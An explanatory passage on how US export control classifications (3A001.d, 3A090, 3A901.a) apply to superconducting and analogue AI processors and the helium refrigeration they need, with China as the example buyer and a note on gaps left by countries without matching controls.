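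China can build large helium refrigeration plants itself. In 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced one that removes 2,500 watts of heat at 4.5 kelvin. It could cool about 1,300 of imec's projected dies. Their total TPP would be about 50 million, four times the amount that BIS treats as significant at an overseas data centre. Cooling is therefore less of a bottleneck for China than designing and making the processors.

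BIS presumes denial for exports of the September 2024 items to China, but not for superconducting digital processors under 3A001.d. A Chinese buyer could therefore face a stricter policy for a silicon control chip than for the superconducting processor used with it. If the processor reaches the thresholds in 3A090, however, 3A001.z places it with the controlled AI chips.

Great Sky's design is harder to classify because its neural networks are analogue, while the relevant part of 3A001.d covers digital circuits. The Bureau of Industry and Security deleted the older entry for neural network chips, 3A001.a.9, in September 2024 on the grounds that 3A090 covers chips for AI. But 3A090 also uses the word "digital". The clearest control may be 3A901.a, which was written for quantum computers. It would cover the chip if the silicon transistors that support its superconducting circuits are designed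 to work at 4.5 kelvin or below.

The new entries apply worldwide, except to countries with equivalent controls. Britain, France, Spain and Canada introduced closely matching lists in 2024 or shortly before. These controls are not part of the Wassenaar Arrangement, although the United States has said it will seek to add them. Until it succeeds, a Chinese buyer can look for coolers and cold-testing equipment in countries without matching controls.
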